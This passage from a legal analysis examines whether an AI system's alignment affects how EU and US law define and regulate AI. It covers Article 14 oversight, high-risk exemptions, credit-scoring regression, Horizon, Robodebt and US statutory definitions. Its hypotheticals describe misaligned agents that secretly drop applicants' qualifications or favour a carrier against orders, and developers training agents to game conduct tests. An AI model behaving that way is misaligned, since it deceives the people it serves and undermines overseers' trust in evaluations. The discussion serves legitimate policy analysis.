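These powers apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The provider either builds the measures into the system before selling it or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

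Effective oversight can't remove a system's autonomy in the legal sense, because every provider who complied with Article 14 would then be exempt from it. For example, a company might sell an agent that ranks job applicants and, to comply with Article 14, let recruiters override the ranking and stop the agent. If this control meant that the agent was no longer an AI system, Article 14 would stop applying to it, and the company could remove the override and the stop button. The agent would then become an AI system again, and the company would have to restore both controls.

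Judging a system's autonomy before the provider adds any safeguards may not save the strict reading, because providers often have to build the safeguards in before the product reaches the market, so there may be no earlier version on sale to judge. Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's "level of autonomy", which implies that a system can have autonomy and an overseer at the same time.

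The argument from Article 14 shows that a power to intervene doesn't cancel autonomy, but it doesn't settle how much independence a system needs. The evidence on that question is still the wording of Article 3(1) and Recital 12.

Good alignment may make Article 14 harder to satisfy in one respect. Recruiters who have seen an agent rank applicants sensibly for a year may stop checking its work, which is the over-reliance that the second item on the list describes. A provider of a very reliable agent might therefore need to do more to keep its overseers alert.

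### Systems that only assist human work

Article 6(3) of the Act releases some systems from the high-risk duties, but not because they are aligned. The release matters for systems in fields on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, lending and education. Freight booking is not on that list, so the wholesaler already has few duties. One is to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning their understanding of the AI systems they work with.

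The Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*, a page on which this non-profit organisation publishes the amended text, gives the general principle. A system in a listed field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The release applies if the system meets any one of four conditions. In recruitment, they might work like this:

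- A narrow procedural task: the agent puts every CV into the same format.
- Improving something a person has already finished: it corrects the grammar of a rejection letter that a recruiter wrote.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them: it flags that a recruiter has begun to mark applicants more harshly, and a person reviews the finding before anyone changes a mark.
- Preparing for an assessment: it translates foreign certificates before a recruiter reads them.

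An agent that ranks the applicants would not fit, because the ranking influences who gets the job. A system in a listed field is also always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour.

The provider initially decides whether Article 6(3) applies. If it concludes its system is not high-risk, it must document the assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to national authorities on request. The employer who only uses the agent has none of these duties.

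The four conditions concern the task that the provider *intends* the system to perform and that task's role in a human decision, so none of them distinguishes an aligned copy from a misaligned one. An aligned agent that ranks applicants remains high-risk however faithfully it follows the employer's criteria. A misaligned agent that is supposed only to reformat CVs but quietly leaves out some people's qualifications could still formally meet the first condition. An authority that discovered the omissions would have good grounds to argue that the agent materially influences decisions, but on a literal reading, meeting one condition is enough to exempt it from the high-risk category.

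Article 6 lets the Commission add new conditions for exempting systems from the high-risk label. It can do so if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems in the listed fields pose no significant risk, provided the change does not reduce the overall level of protection. In theory, the Commission could give alignment more weight by writing a condition for systems with proven good conduct. The evidence would be hard to produce because current tests support only narrow claims about particular versions and tasks. A system that met such a condition would lose the high-risk label but would still be an AI system under Article 3(1).

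### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The Omnibus did not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), which still reads as it did when the Commission issued its guidelines. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changes the Act's list of definitions only by redefining "safety component" and adding two definitions of smaller companies.

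The main change was to the timetable. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a complete copy of the new law, gives these dates:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
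| New bans on AI that makes certain sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Act's definition of an AI system and its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the duty of human oversight in Article 14 does not apply yet. EU lawmakers said they delayed it because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act still regulates too much. The changes did not narrow the definition, so she is right on that point.

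The Omnibus also simplified registration for systems that Article 6(3) exempts from high-risk classification. Providers enter less information, but they must still register the system and document why they consider it exempt.

The original Act applied its high-risk duties directly to AI safety components in machines. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different list, so only a few of the Act's articles now apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

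Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI system should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker. They argue that until the new rules arrive, manufacturers have no equivalent AI-specific legal duties, and that voluntary standards can't replace such duties. The high-risk duties for other products also begin only on 2 August 2028, so the gap is smaller than it first appears. Workers around machines would be worse off than others only if the Commission missed its deadline or wrote weaker rules. The Omnibus requires a consistent level of protection, but Ståhl and Romani are right that nobody yet knows exactly how each safeguard will carry over.

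The forklift's software is outside this part of the law because it is part of a machine, not because it behaves well, and it is still an AI system. Good behavior doesn't take a part outside the new definition of a safety component either. The definition covers parts whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, as well as parts whose failure would endanger people or property. The second criterion applies however unlikely failure is, so a braking system that has never failed to detect a pedestrian is still a safety component.

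One of the new bans does depend on how a system behaves. From 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban always applies to providers of systems meant to produce such material. It applies to providers of general image generators only where such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it. The Omnibus lists "refusal training" as a possible safeguard, along with content filters and cleaning training data. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, so it is a form of alignment.

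The ban could therefore keep one image generator off the market while allowing a company to sell another of equal size and ability that reliably refuses. Both would still be AI systems under Article 3(1). The one that refuses gets lighter treatment for a single, clearly described harm, and a regulator can check a claim about that harm much more easily than a claim of general alignment.

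## The dispute over credit scoring models in the EU

European banks and insurers argue that the AI Act should not cover their older statistical models, largely because people can explain and predict what those models do. The argument matters most for credit scoring, because the Act treats AI systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score as high-risk, and the high-risk duties don't apply to a model that isn't an AI system. The developer of a well-aligned agent might one day make a similar argument, though the banks don't mention alignment.

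### A credit score worked out by hand

Many of the disputed models use logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. Suppose a bank uses three facts about each applicant. Its model, which lenders call a scorecard, multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results to a starting value:

*z* = −3.0 + 0.4*d* + 0.8*m* − 0.1*y*

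Here *d* is the share of income that goes on debts, in tens of percentage points, *m* is the number of payments missed in the past two years, and *y* is the number of years in the current job. Another formula turns *z* into a probability of default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose an applicant spends 30% of her income on debts, has missed one payment and has held her job for five years. Her *z* is −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.5, which gives a probability of 18%. If the bank lends only below 10%, it turns her down. Without the missed payment, her *z* would be −2.3 and her probability 9%, so she would get the loan. The bank can tell her that the missed payment made the difference, and anyone with the formula could have predicted the result.

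The bank's staff chose the three facts, but the weights came from records of past loans. Suppose a model had only one input, whether the borrower had missed a payment. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers with no missed payment defaulted (odds of 1 to 9), as did 20 of 100 borrowers with one missed payment (odds of 1 to 4), the odds of default were 2.25 times as high for the second group. In logistic regression, the weight on a missed payment is the natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.81. If the bank refitted the model after a recession in which 30 of the 100 had defaulted, the weight would rise to 1.35 without anyone rewriting the program. With several inputs, a computer adjusts all the weights together until the formula makes the recorded defaults and repayments as probable as it can.

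Fitting a credit scorecard is supervised learning, which the European Commission counts as an AI technique in its guidelines. Once the scorecard is in use, however, it learns nothing more until the bank's staff refit it.

### The industry's case

The European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring*, a joint statement of January 2024 with six other finance associations, argues that such models are not AI when lenders use them on their own. The models follow predetermined rules and do not keep learning. They have limited autonomy because they work within parameters that human programmers set. They are transparent, so an auditor can follow each result, which is often impossible with deep learning. The associations add that lenders have used these techniques under effective supervision for decades.

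The European Central Bank (2026) makes the argument from transparency more carefully. A regression model has a small, stable set of parameters, and statisticians have well-tested ways to measure how each one affects the result. The bank reasons that the Act's heavier duties mainly address "black-box" systems, so applying them to regression would add costs without reducing risk much.

The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) uses car insurance to illustrate the contrast. In its regression model, moving up one regional class adds 0.18 to the logarithm of the expected number of claims, raising the expected number by about 20%. A neural network fitted to the same invented data gave predictions that rose and fell irregularly in places, and nobody could read the effect of a driver's age directly from its equation.

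This is good evidence that regression is easier to explain, but it doesn't make regression rule-based. The actuaries write that experts specify the whole model equation, including its parameters. Yet they label the weights in their example "Estimate" and describe an update as a new statistical estimation from selected data. Experts decide which data the model learns from and when, and they check the result, but they don't write the weights. The claim of limited autonomy is also weak under the Commission's low threshold, since the scorecard produces a probability that no person specified.

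### How the banks got their exclusion

The finance associations first tried to change the Act's explanatory text. A draft recital from the European Parliament warned that fairly simple techniques might also need regulation, "in particular" when developers combined them with machine learning. The European Banking Federation and its partners wanted to add regression to the list of simple techniques and insert the word "only" to limit the concern to combined systems. Recital 12 as adopted doesn't mention regression, which left the question to the Commission's guidelines.

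The banks seemed to be losing at first. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024), a report for the news service MLex, said the Commission had told member states it considered these techniques to be AI. Two months later, a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression delayed the guidelines, according to *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The guidelines came out the next day, 6 February 2025, and *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they excluded logistic regression, as the banks had asked.

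Leaseurope, a federation of leasing and rental associations that had signed the joint statement, says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it and other finance groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower reading. As a lobby group, it has an interest in claiming success, but the timing is consistent with its account. Leaseurope also admits that the guidelines remain open to interpretation, and a close reading confirms this.

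### What paragraphs 40 to 51 exclude

These paragraphs of the guidelines describe software that falls outside the definition of an AI system, and some of the exclusions are uncontroversial. A spreadsheet without AI features follows explicit instructions, as does a database search for last month's customers. A chart of regional sales presents data without recommending anything, and a traditional chess program applies a scoring formula that a programmer wrote.

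Paragraph 41 adds systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" but have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output on their own. Paragraph 42 then excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This wording can be read in two ways. Regression may itself be an example of excluded software, which is how the banks understand it. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on a legal blog, also treats the exclusion as explicit. Or regression may be an example of the older methods that the excluded software speeds up. A program that helped a bank fit its scorecard faster would then fall outside the Act, but the scorecard itself could still be covered.

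The examples that follow favour the narrower exclusion. One is a machine learning model that approximates cloud physics to speed up a weather forecast. Another predicts network traffic to help a satellite allocate its bandwidth, and neither assesses a person. But the next sentence of paragraph 42 refers to "those models" that can infer without going beyond basic data processing, which fits regression models better than software for speeding them up. The text supports both sides, perhaps because the Commission's departments had disagreed so recently.

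The reason it gives is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. Paragraph 46 defines basic data processing as working without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of a system's life. The scorecard learned its weights from loan records, so it doesn't fit that description.

The Commission suggests that a system may do no more than basic data processing if people have "used [it] in consolidated manner for many years". Long use has some value as evidence, because lenders have seen scorecards go through recessions and know many of the ways they fail. But a system's age is little guide to how it works, and the guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although these date from the 1970s. If the test were applied generally, McCarthy's remark that AI loses its name once it works would become a rule of law, and today's language models could leave the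 Act simply by staying in use. The Commission says only that long use "could be" an indication, so a court could give it very little weight.

The test is also less necessary because, according to a footnote, a transitional rule already benefits systems on the market before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties were then due to begin.

Paragraph 49 creates a different problem by excluding every system whose "performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Such a system is excluded "due to its performance", even if it technically uses machine learning. The paragraph's harmless examples are predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and predicting a share price from its historical average. Analysts use such forecasts as a baseline to see whether a more advanced model is worth having.

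Read literally, however, the paragraph covers much more. Suppose a lender builds a large neural network to predict defaults, and it turns out to be no more accurate than assuming that every applicant is an average borrower. Because an average would perform just as well, the network's poor accuracy would put it outside the Act, even though the lender would still be using it to refuse particular people for reasons nobody could explain. A sensible court would probably confine the paragraph to systems as simple as its examples. It is doubtful that a scorecard is that simple, since, unlike an average, it distinguishes between borrowers.

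### Whether scorecards are still covered

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, rejects the banks' reading. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 mentions regression only in the context of improving optimisation, and that the Act still covers regression used to make decisions about people. It relies on paragraph 45, which contrasts adjustments that make a computation more efficient with adjustments to a system's "decision making models".

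That contrast helps explain the weather and satellite examples, but it is an awkward basis for treating scorecards as AI, because a scorecard in daily use doesn't adjust its decision model. ICCL has a stronger argument from Recital 12, under which AI goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL points out that any one of the three is enough. The scorecard has learned from data, and a recital of the Act carries more weight in court than the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

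In the worked example, the applicant with no missed payments had a 9% probability of default and would get her loan. If she had just returned to work after some years of caring for a child, her years in the current job would fall from five to zero, her probability of default would rise to 14%, and the bank would refuse her. Everyone could see which weight was responsible, but that doesn't settle whether the bank should hold a career break against her.

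The industry no longer treats the matter as closed. In April 2026, the German Banking Industry Committee reported signs that the EU's AI Office might be reconsidering its position, in *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act*, a paper written for about 2,500 banks and insurers. It added that some national authorities had difficulty interpreting the definition, and asked the Commission to confirm that stand-alone regression models are not AI.

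A month earlier, the European Central Bank had asked for the Act or the guidelines to expressly exclude regression models for credit scoring from the *high-risk* category. This request would hardly have been necessary if paragraph 42 had already taken these models out of the Act. The Digital Omnibus then left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat assessing creditworthiness and establishing a credit score as distinct uses, each with its own definition. This helps a lender work out whether an AI system is high-risk, but the lender first has to know whether it has an AI system. *AI regulation in financial services*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that this first question still depends on the facts where a lender combines statistics with automated inference or decisions.

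According to the same article, the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, finished comparing the AI Act with banking law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. This weakens any claim that a bank could not comply with both, although some work might be duplicated. The finding doesn't settle whether a scorecard is AI, since the two sets of rules can be compatible whether or not the AI Act covers scorecards.

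The industry's complaint about double regulation is also weaker than it looks. The European Central Bank notes that the AI Act already treats banks as complying with some of its provisions if they meet similar duties under financial law. It also says that banking supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the Act, because they have a different mandate. Their main concern is whether the bank is sound, and a bank could remain sound while using a scorecard that unfairly denies credit to parents returning to work.

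### Incentives to be simple or obscure

A legal definition of AI also affects which systems people build. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, wrote about this in WIRED in March 2022, while the European Parliament was discussing the Act. Some of those involved wanted to limit the term AI to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning that people would ordinarily call intelligent. Bryson warned that this could lead companies to choose needlessly obscure designs so that their products counted as "more AI" and gained the prestige and funding attached to the term, or to choose simple designs solely to avoid oversight.

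According to the Hertie School's summary of the essay, she also warned that a badly drawn definition "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system". She preferred a simple, broad definition, which would encourage developers to build AI that is clear and easy to maintain.

The German Association of Actuaries draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that insurers have less reason to choose a transparent model if using it brings largely the same duties as using a neural network. Lighter duties for simple models would reward transparency and let supervisors concentrate on systems that outsiders find hard to examine. On this view, the move to simple models that Bryson regards as an escape would be an improvement.

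The actuaries are right that relief would encourage simple models, but they overlook that the same duties can take less work to meet when the model is simple. A bank can explain a scorecard with three weights on one page, and a loan officer can check a result with a calculator. Documenting a neural network and training staff to oversee it would take much more work. Under a law that covered both, banks would therefore still have a reason to choose the scorecard, and somebody would still have to check whether its weights were fair.

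Bryson's concern about prestige probably applies more to a start-up looking for investors than to a bank, which would take on expensive duties for a label that few borrowers care about. Her concern about escaping oversight applies directly to banks, since they are asking to be left out. *From Definition to Regulation* (Bryson, 2025) calls the Act as adopted "rock-solid". The Act's definition does not require complexity, so any relief for simple models has to come from the word "infers" and from guidelines that don't bind a court.

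### Horizon and Robodebt

The case for relief depends on the assumption that simple or rule-based software needs less oversight. Two public scandals, in Britain and Australia, show how much harm such software can do.

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which began using it in its branches in 1999. Bugs made it report shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded the missing money from the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could have caused such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions by statute.

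Software can follow rules that people wrote and still be opaque to those whose lives it affects. Horizon did not learn from data, but it was a very large program, and the branch managers had no access to the records that could have shown what had gone wrong. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

An Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a much simpler calculation. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job, the average was A$1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore appeared to have hidden that amount in every fortnight of unemployment, even though every report was true.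 The person then had to disprove the debt. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$721 million, and a royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could have predicted its results exactly, including the wrong ones. This simplicity helped critics, who needed only a few payslips to show the mistake in a particular case, whereas exposing Horizon took years of litigation and expert evidence. But Robodebt still ran for about four years. Transparency helps only if someone with the power to stop a system examines it and acts.

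Horizon ran on rules that people wrote, and Robodebt's average is basic data processing, so both would fall outside the AI Act even if ICCL won the argument about scorecards. The two cases therefore don't prove that logistic regression should count as AI, but they support a broader version of Bryson's worry about lost oversight, which is that people need protection from automated decisions whether or not the software is AI. EU data protection law already provides some of this protection. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied that law's rules on automated decisions to credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, and the outcome didn't depend on whether the scoring method was AI.

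### From simple models to aligned ones

The German Banking Industry Committee writes that with logistic regression "the risk of unexpected behaviour is significantly lower" than with neural networks. The developer of an aligned agent could try to borrow this argument, saying that if a low risk of unexpected behaviour exempts a scorecard from the law, it should also exempt a freight agent that reliably follows orders.

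However, the two kinds of predictability have different sources. A supervisor who has the scorecard's formula can calculate the result for every possible applicant in advance. The aligned agent has billions of weights, and reading them would not tell the supervisor which carrier it will choose. Confidence in the agent comes from its behaviour in tests, which may not carry over to new situations. The committee's claim about unexpected behaviour also depends on regression being simple and easy to interpret, and alignment does not make a language model either of these things.

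The Commission's reasons for excluding simple software also don't fit the aligned agent. Paragraph 41 refers to a limited capacity to analyse patterns, but the aligned copy has the same capacity as the misaligned one. No basic statistical rule could book freight as well as either copy. Long use is the only reason that might eventually apply, and it would apply to any established system, including one that had behaved badly for years.

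If better tools for reading a model's internal activity one day let inspectors trace each booking as easily as a credit score, the argument from transparency would extend to large models. It would also extend to the misaligned copy, since inspectors could see its bias toward one carrier just as clearly. A model would then qualify for the exemption by being readable, regardless of what inspectors found in it.

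An exemption for aligned models would also be easier to abuse than one for simple models. An inspector can check that a scorecard is simple by counting its weights, but a developer can train an agent to do well on a known test of good conduct without improving its conduct much elsewhere. Simplicity can also be misleading if a lender moves the complicated work to an earlier step. Suppose the bank has a well-aligned language model read each applicant's bank statements and rate her financial stability from 0 to 10, and adds this rating to the scorecard with a weight of −0.3. The formula still fits on one line. The bank can tell an applicant that a rating of 3 instead of 7 raised her *z* by 1.2, but it can't show her how the model arrived at 3.

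The German committee accepts that regression can be part of an AI system when another component shapes the decision in ways that fixed rules don't determine. The European Central Bank's proposed exclusion likewise does not cover regression inside a more complex AI system. So even by the finance industry's own test, adding the language model would make the bank's scorecard part of an AI system, however well aligned the model was.

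## Two US federal definitions: human oversight and human-defined objectives

US federal law has two main definitions of AI, and alignment could affect whether a system meets either one. Part of the older definition covers systems that work "without significant human oversight", so an agent that obeys its supervisor might fall outside that part. The newer definition refers to "human-defined objectives" and might exclude an agent that ignores the objectives people give it.

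### The five items in section 238(g)

Congress put the older definition in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, the Aspen Digital handbook, reprint it in full. Under section 238(g), AI includes:

1. a system that works "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that can learn from experience and get better "when exposed to data sets"
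2. a system that solves tasks calling for human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or communication
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network
4. a set of techniques, such as machine learning, meant to approximate a cognitive task
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that plans and acts to achieve goals.

A system has to fit only one of these items, and item 1 itself contains two alternatives:

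(unpredictable circumstances *and* no significant human oversight) *or* an ability to learn

Because "unpredictable" describes the circumstances, even an entirely predictable machine can meet that condition. For example, a drainage pump that switches on whenever water reaches a certain height behaves predictably even though the timing of floods is unpredictable.

Obedience does matter to the oversight condition. If a manager watches both freight agents, and oversight means a real power to override or stop a system, only the aligned copy is under significant oversight, which leaves the misaligned copy as the only one that meets the first alternative in item 1.

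The aligned copy still qualifies as AI under the rest of the definition. It learned to book freight from data, which satisfies the second half of item 1 whether or not anyone supervises it. Its developer might object that the model is frozen and can no longer learn. The phrase "when exposed to data sets" weakens this objection, since a frozen model could still improve if the developer trained it again. Even if a court accepted the objection, booking freight takes planning and communication (item 2), the model is a neural network (item 3), its developer used machine learning (item 4), and item 5 explicitly mentions software agents.

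The oversight condition therefore determines whether a machine counts as AI only when no other item in the definition covers it, as with the pump. Read literally, item 1 covers the pump when nobody is watching it, but not when an engineer stands beside it ready to switch it off. Alignment research has little to do with such machines.

The condition would matter much more on its own, for example if a state copied only the first half of item 1 into a law. The state's courts would have to decide how much oversight is "significant", because the definition sets no threshold, as Mark Dalton points out in his handbook entry on section 238(g). Oversight could mean a manager approving every booking, checking one in fifty or only answering the phone if something goes wrong.

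Under the imaginary state law, software could also become AI if budget cuts eliminated the job of the person supervising it. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department no longer considers it practical to have a person check the work of its AI.

### A definition written for a committee

The wording comes from the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill introduced in the US Congress in December 2017. The bill would have created a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce on AI and allowed the committee to revise the definition. The first item in the bill's definition is nearly the same as item 1 of section 238(g), but it has a comma after "circumstances". The comma makes it clearer that the system, rather than its circumstances, must lack oversight.

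Two other changes matter more. In the bill, the words about tasks that require human-like abilities described only the systems in the first item. The defence act made them a separate item, which gives a supervised system another way to qualify. Congress also left out a sentence under which a system counted as using more AI if it performed its tasks in a more human-like way. That sentence may have suited a committee's discussions, but a scope test has to establish whether a system is covered at all.

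Congress did not treat the new version as final either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), section 238 also directed the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 2019.

In the Defense Department, the definition helped officials coordinate AI projects, track spending and justify larger budgets. This can reverse the incentive to avoid the label, because a supplier bidding for AI funding would want its obedient agent to meet the definition. Dalton warns of "AI washing", in which suppliers describe ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige. Dalton also considers the definition too broad and vague for regulation, which needs more precision than budgeting does.

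### The budget office's note on oversight

Section 238(g) gained a wider role in March 2024 through a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. The memorandum, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covers agencies' own use of AI.

Some commenters on the draft thought the definition was too narrow. One wrote that it was inconsistent with President Biden's executive order on AI, and others wanted it to mention automated decision systems. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that it had followed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required it to write the memorandum. That law refers back to section 238(g). OMB declined to add automated decision systems because some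 of them don't use AI. A scheme like Robodebt, which made its decisions by simple division, would therefore have stayed outside the memorandum.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It keeps the section 238(g) definition and adds four notes on how agencies should interpret it:

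- The definition covers machine learning in its various forms, including generative AI.
- It excludes systems whose behaviour people have defined entirely by rules, and systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly.
- No system is too simple to count, however few parameters it has.
- The definition covers systems that are "fully autonomous, partially autonomous, and not autonomous", and systems that operate "both with and without human oversight".

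The fourth note closes the gap in item 1 for federal agencies. Suppose an agency uses the aligned freight agent under close supervision, and its lawyer argues that the agent isn't AI because a manager can stop it. That argument fails under the note, and nobody has to decide how much oversight is significant. The note is also broader than the EU's AI Act, which requires at least a little autonomy.

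Section 238(g) already covers supervised systems through the word "or" and the other four items. The note leaves the statute unchanged, and for a language model it mainly confirms what a careful reading would show. It matters more for a system that may not clearly fit any of those items.

The second note narrows the definition by excluding the unattended drainage pump, which literally meets item 1 but follows only rules that people wrote. The exclusion doesn't cover the aligned freight agent. The agent may have learned from records of a clerk's bookings, but it can book a route that the clerk never used, so it does more than repeat an observed practice exactly.

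The third note would settle much of the European argument over credit scoring, because a federal agency could not argue that its three-weight scorecard is too simple to be AI. The scorecard's weights come from past loans, so it is a product of supervised learning, which the first note includes.

M-25-21 also adopts a separate definition of "AI system" from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. It covers "dynamic or static machine learning algorithms", and the word "static" would make it hard to argue that freezing a model exempts it. The definition excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. This exclusion depends on how common the product is, so it would apply even if the product behaved badly.

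The stricter duties in M-25-21 depend on how an agency uses a system. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on matters such as people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used in transporting hazardous chemicals is high-impact. If an agency let the freight agent choose how to ship chlorine, the agency would have to test the agent beforehand, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train its operators.

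The agency would also have to provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm from an error. If oversight stopped the agent from being AI, complying with this duty would end the duty, as it would under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. OMB also tells agencies to count the risks of AI whether or not a person oversees the decision.

An agency can have lighter duties for software that still meets the definition of AI. For example, the federal government's personnel office said in August 2026 that some AI uses in hiring, including support for evaluating applicants, probably don't belong in a category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

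OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memorandum numbered M-26-04, covers the purchase of large language models. It defines such a model as a generative AI model trained on vast and diverse data to answer users in natural language. The definition mentions neither autonomy nor oversight. Agencies must require in new contracts that the models be truthful and politically neutral, and that they acknowledge uncertainty. The government therefore requires a kind of alignment from the models it buys, and a model that complies is still covered by the memorandum.

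M-26-04 doesn't replace M-25-21, and the White House's list of memoranda showed no replacement as of early July 2026.

### Human-defined objectives

The newer definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (U.S. Code, 2024), comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect in January 2021. It defines AI as a machine-based system that, given some "human-defined objectives", "can" predict outcomes, recommend actions or make decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. It adds that AI systems perceive their environments, turn those perceptions into models and use the models to work out options.

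Section 9401(3) contains no test of autonomy or oversight, so the manager's power to stop the aligned copy is irrelevant to this definition. Nathan Walker, who wrote the entry on this law in Cavello and colleagues' handbook, sees the omission of the oversight phrase as a step towards a broader scope.

Read literally, the phrase about objectives reverses the original worry. The wholesaler tells the aligned agent to get a shipment to Hamburg by Friday, and the agent pursues that human-defined objective. The misaligned copy pursues an objective nobody defined, giving business to its favourite carrier, so it fits the definition less well than the aligned one. Weitzel warned about this gap, and Walker makes a similar criticism that AI agents increasingly define their own intentions.

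One reply is that people set a system's objectives even if the system later departs from them. The developer chose what to reward in training, and the wholesaler gave the misaligned copy the same instructions as the aligned one. A courier who goes fishing instead of delivering parcels still has a job that the employer defined. Margaret Mitchell, another contributor to the handbook, also argues that people help define objectives that a system works out for itself.

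This reply is persuasive for ordinary commercial agents, but if an objective is "human-defined" whenever people started the process that led to it, the phrase excludes almost nothing. Courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect. That reading also stretches the meaning of "defined", because the developer's choices may have caused the preference for one carrier without anyone choosing it.

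A better answer is that the word "can" in section 9401(3) refers to what a system is able to do for human-defined objectives, not to what it always does. The misaligned copy can still plan a route to Hamburg on request, even though it also places unwanted orders. The definition therefore covers both copies, because alignment mainly changes an agent's disposition rather than its capability. On this reading, "human-defined objectives" keeps some meaning, since a system would have to be able to work on an objective that people give it.

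The requirement of human-defined objectives is harder to apply when one machine delegates to another, and aligned systems may do this too. Suppose the aligned agent divides its work and tells a second agent to find the cheapest refrigerated container. A program wrote the second agent's immediate objective, but the task still serves the wholesaler's order, so a court would probably find a human-defined objective somewhere in the chain. The argument for that finding becomes weaker as the chain grows longer and the agents have more freedom to decide what needs doing.

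Walker would amend the law to cover "direct or indirect" human-defined objectives. That wording would cover the second agent, whose task comes indirectly from the wholesaler. It might not cover a preference that emerged by accident in training, although the word "can" would still help.

### Why the OECD dropped the phrase

Congress took the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system. In November 2023 the OECD replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives", but Congress did not update section 9401(3) to match.

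The OECD explained that the change reflected a scientific consensus that developers do not always program objectives directly. An objective may be implicit in rules that people wrote, or the system may be able to learn new ones. A self-driving car, for example, may follow traffic rules without representing their purpose, which is to protect lives.

The OECD's other example is ChatGPT. The model learned some objectives that its developers did not program directly, partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Developers use this method to align models, so an aligned model's general objectives are also partly implicit. If "human-defined" required a person to write an objective into the software, the aligned freight agent's general helpfulness would not qualify either. Only its specific instructions,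 such as the deadline in Hamburg, would clearly qualify.

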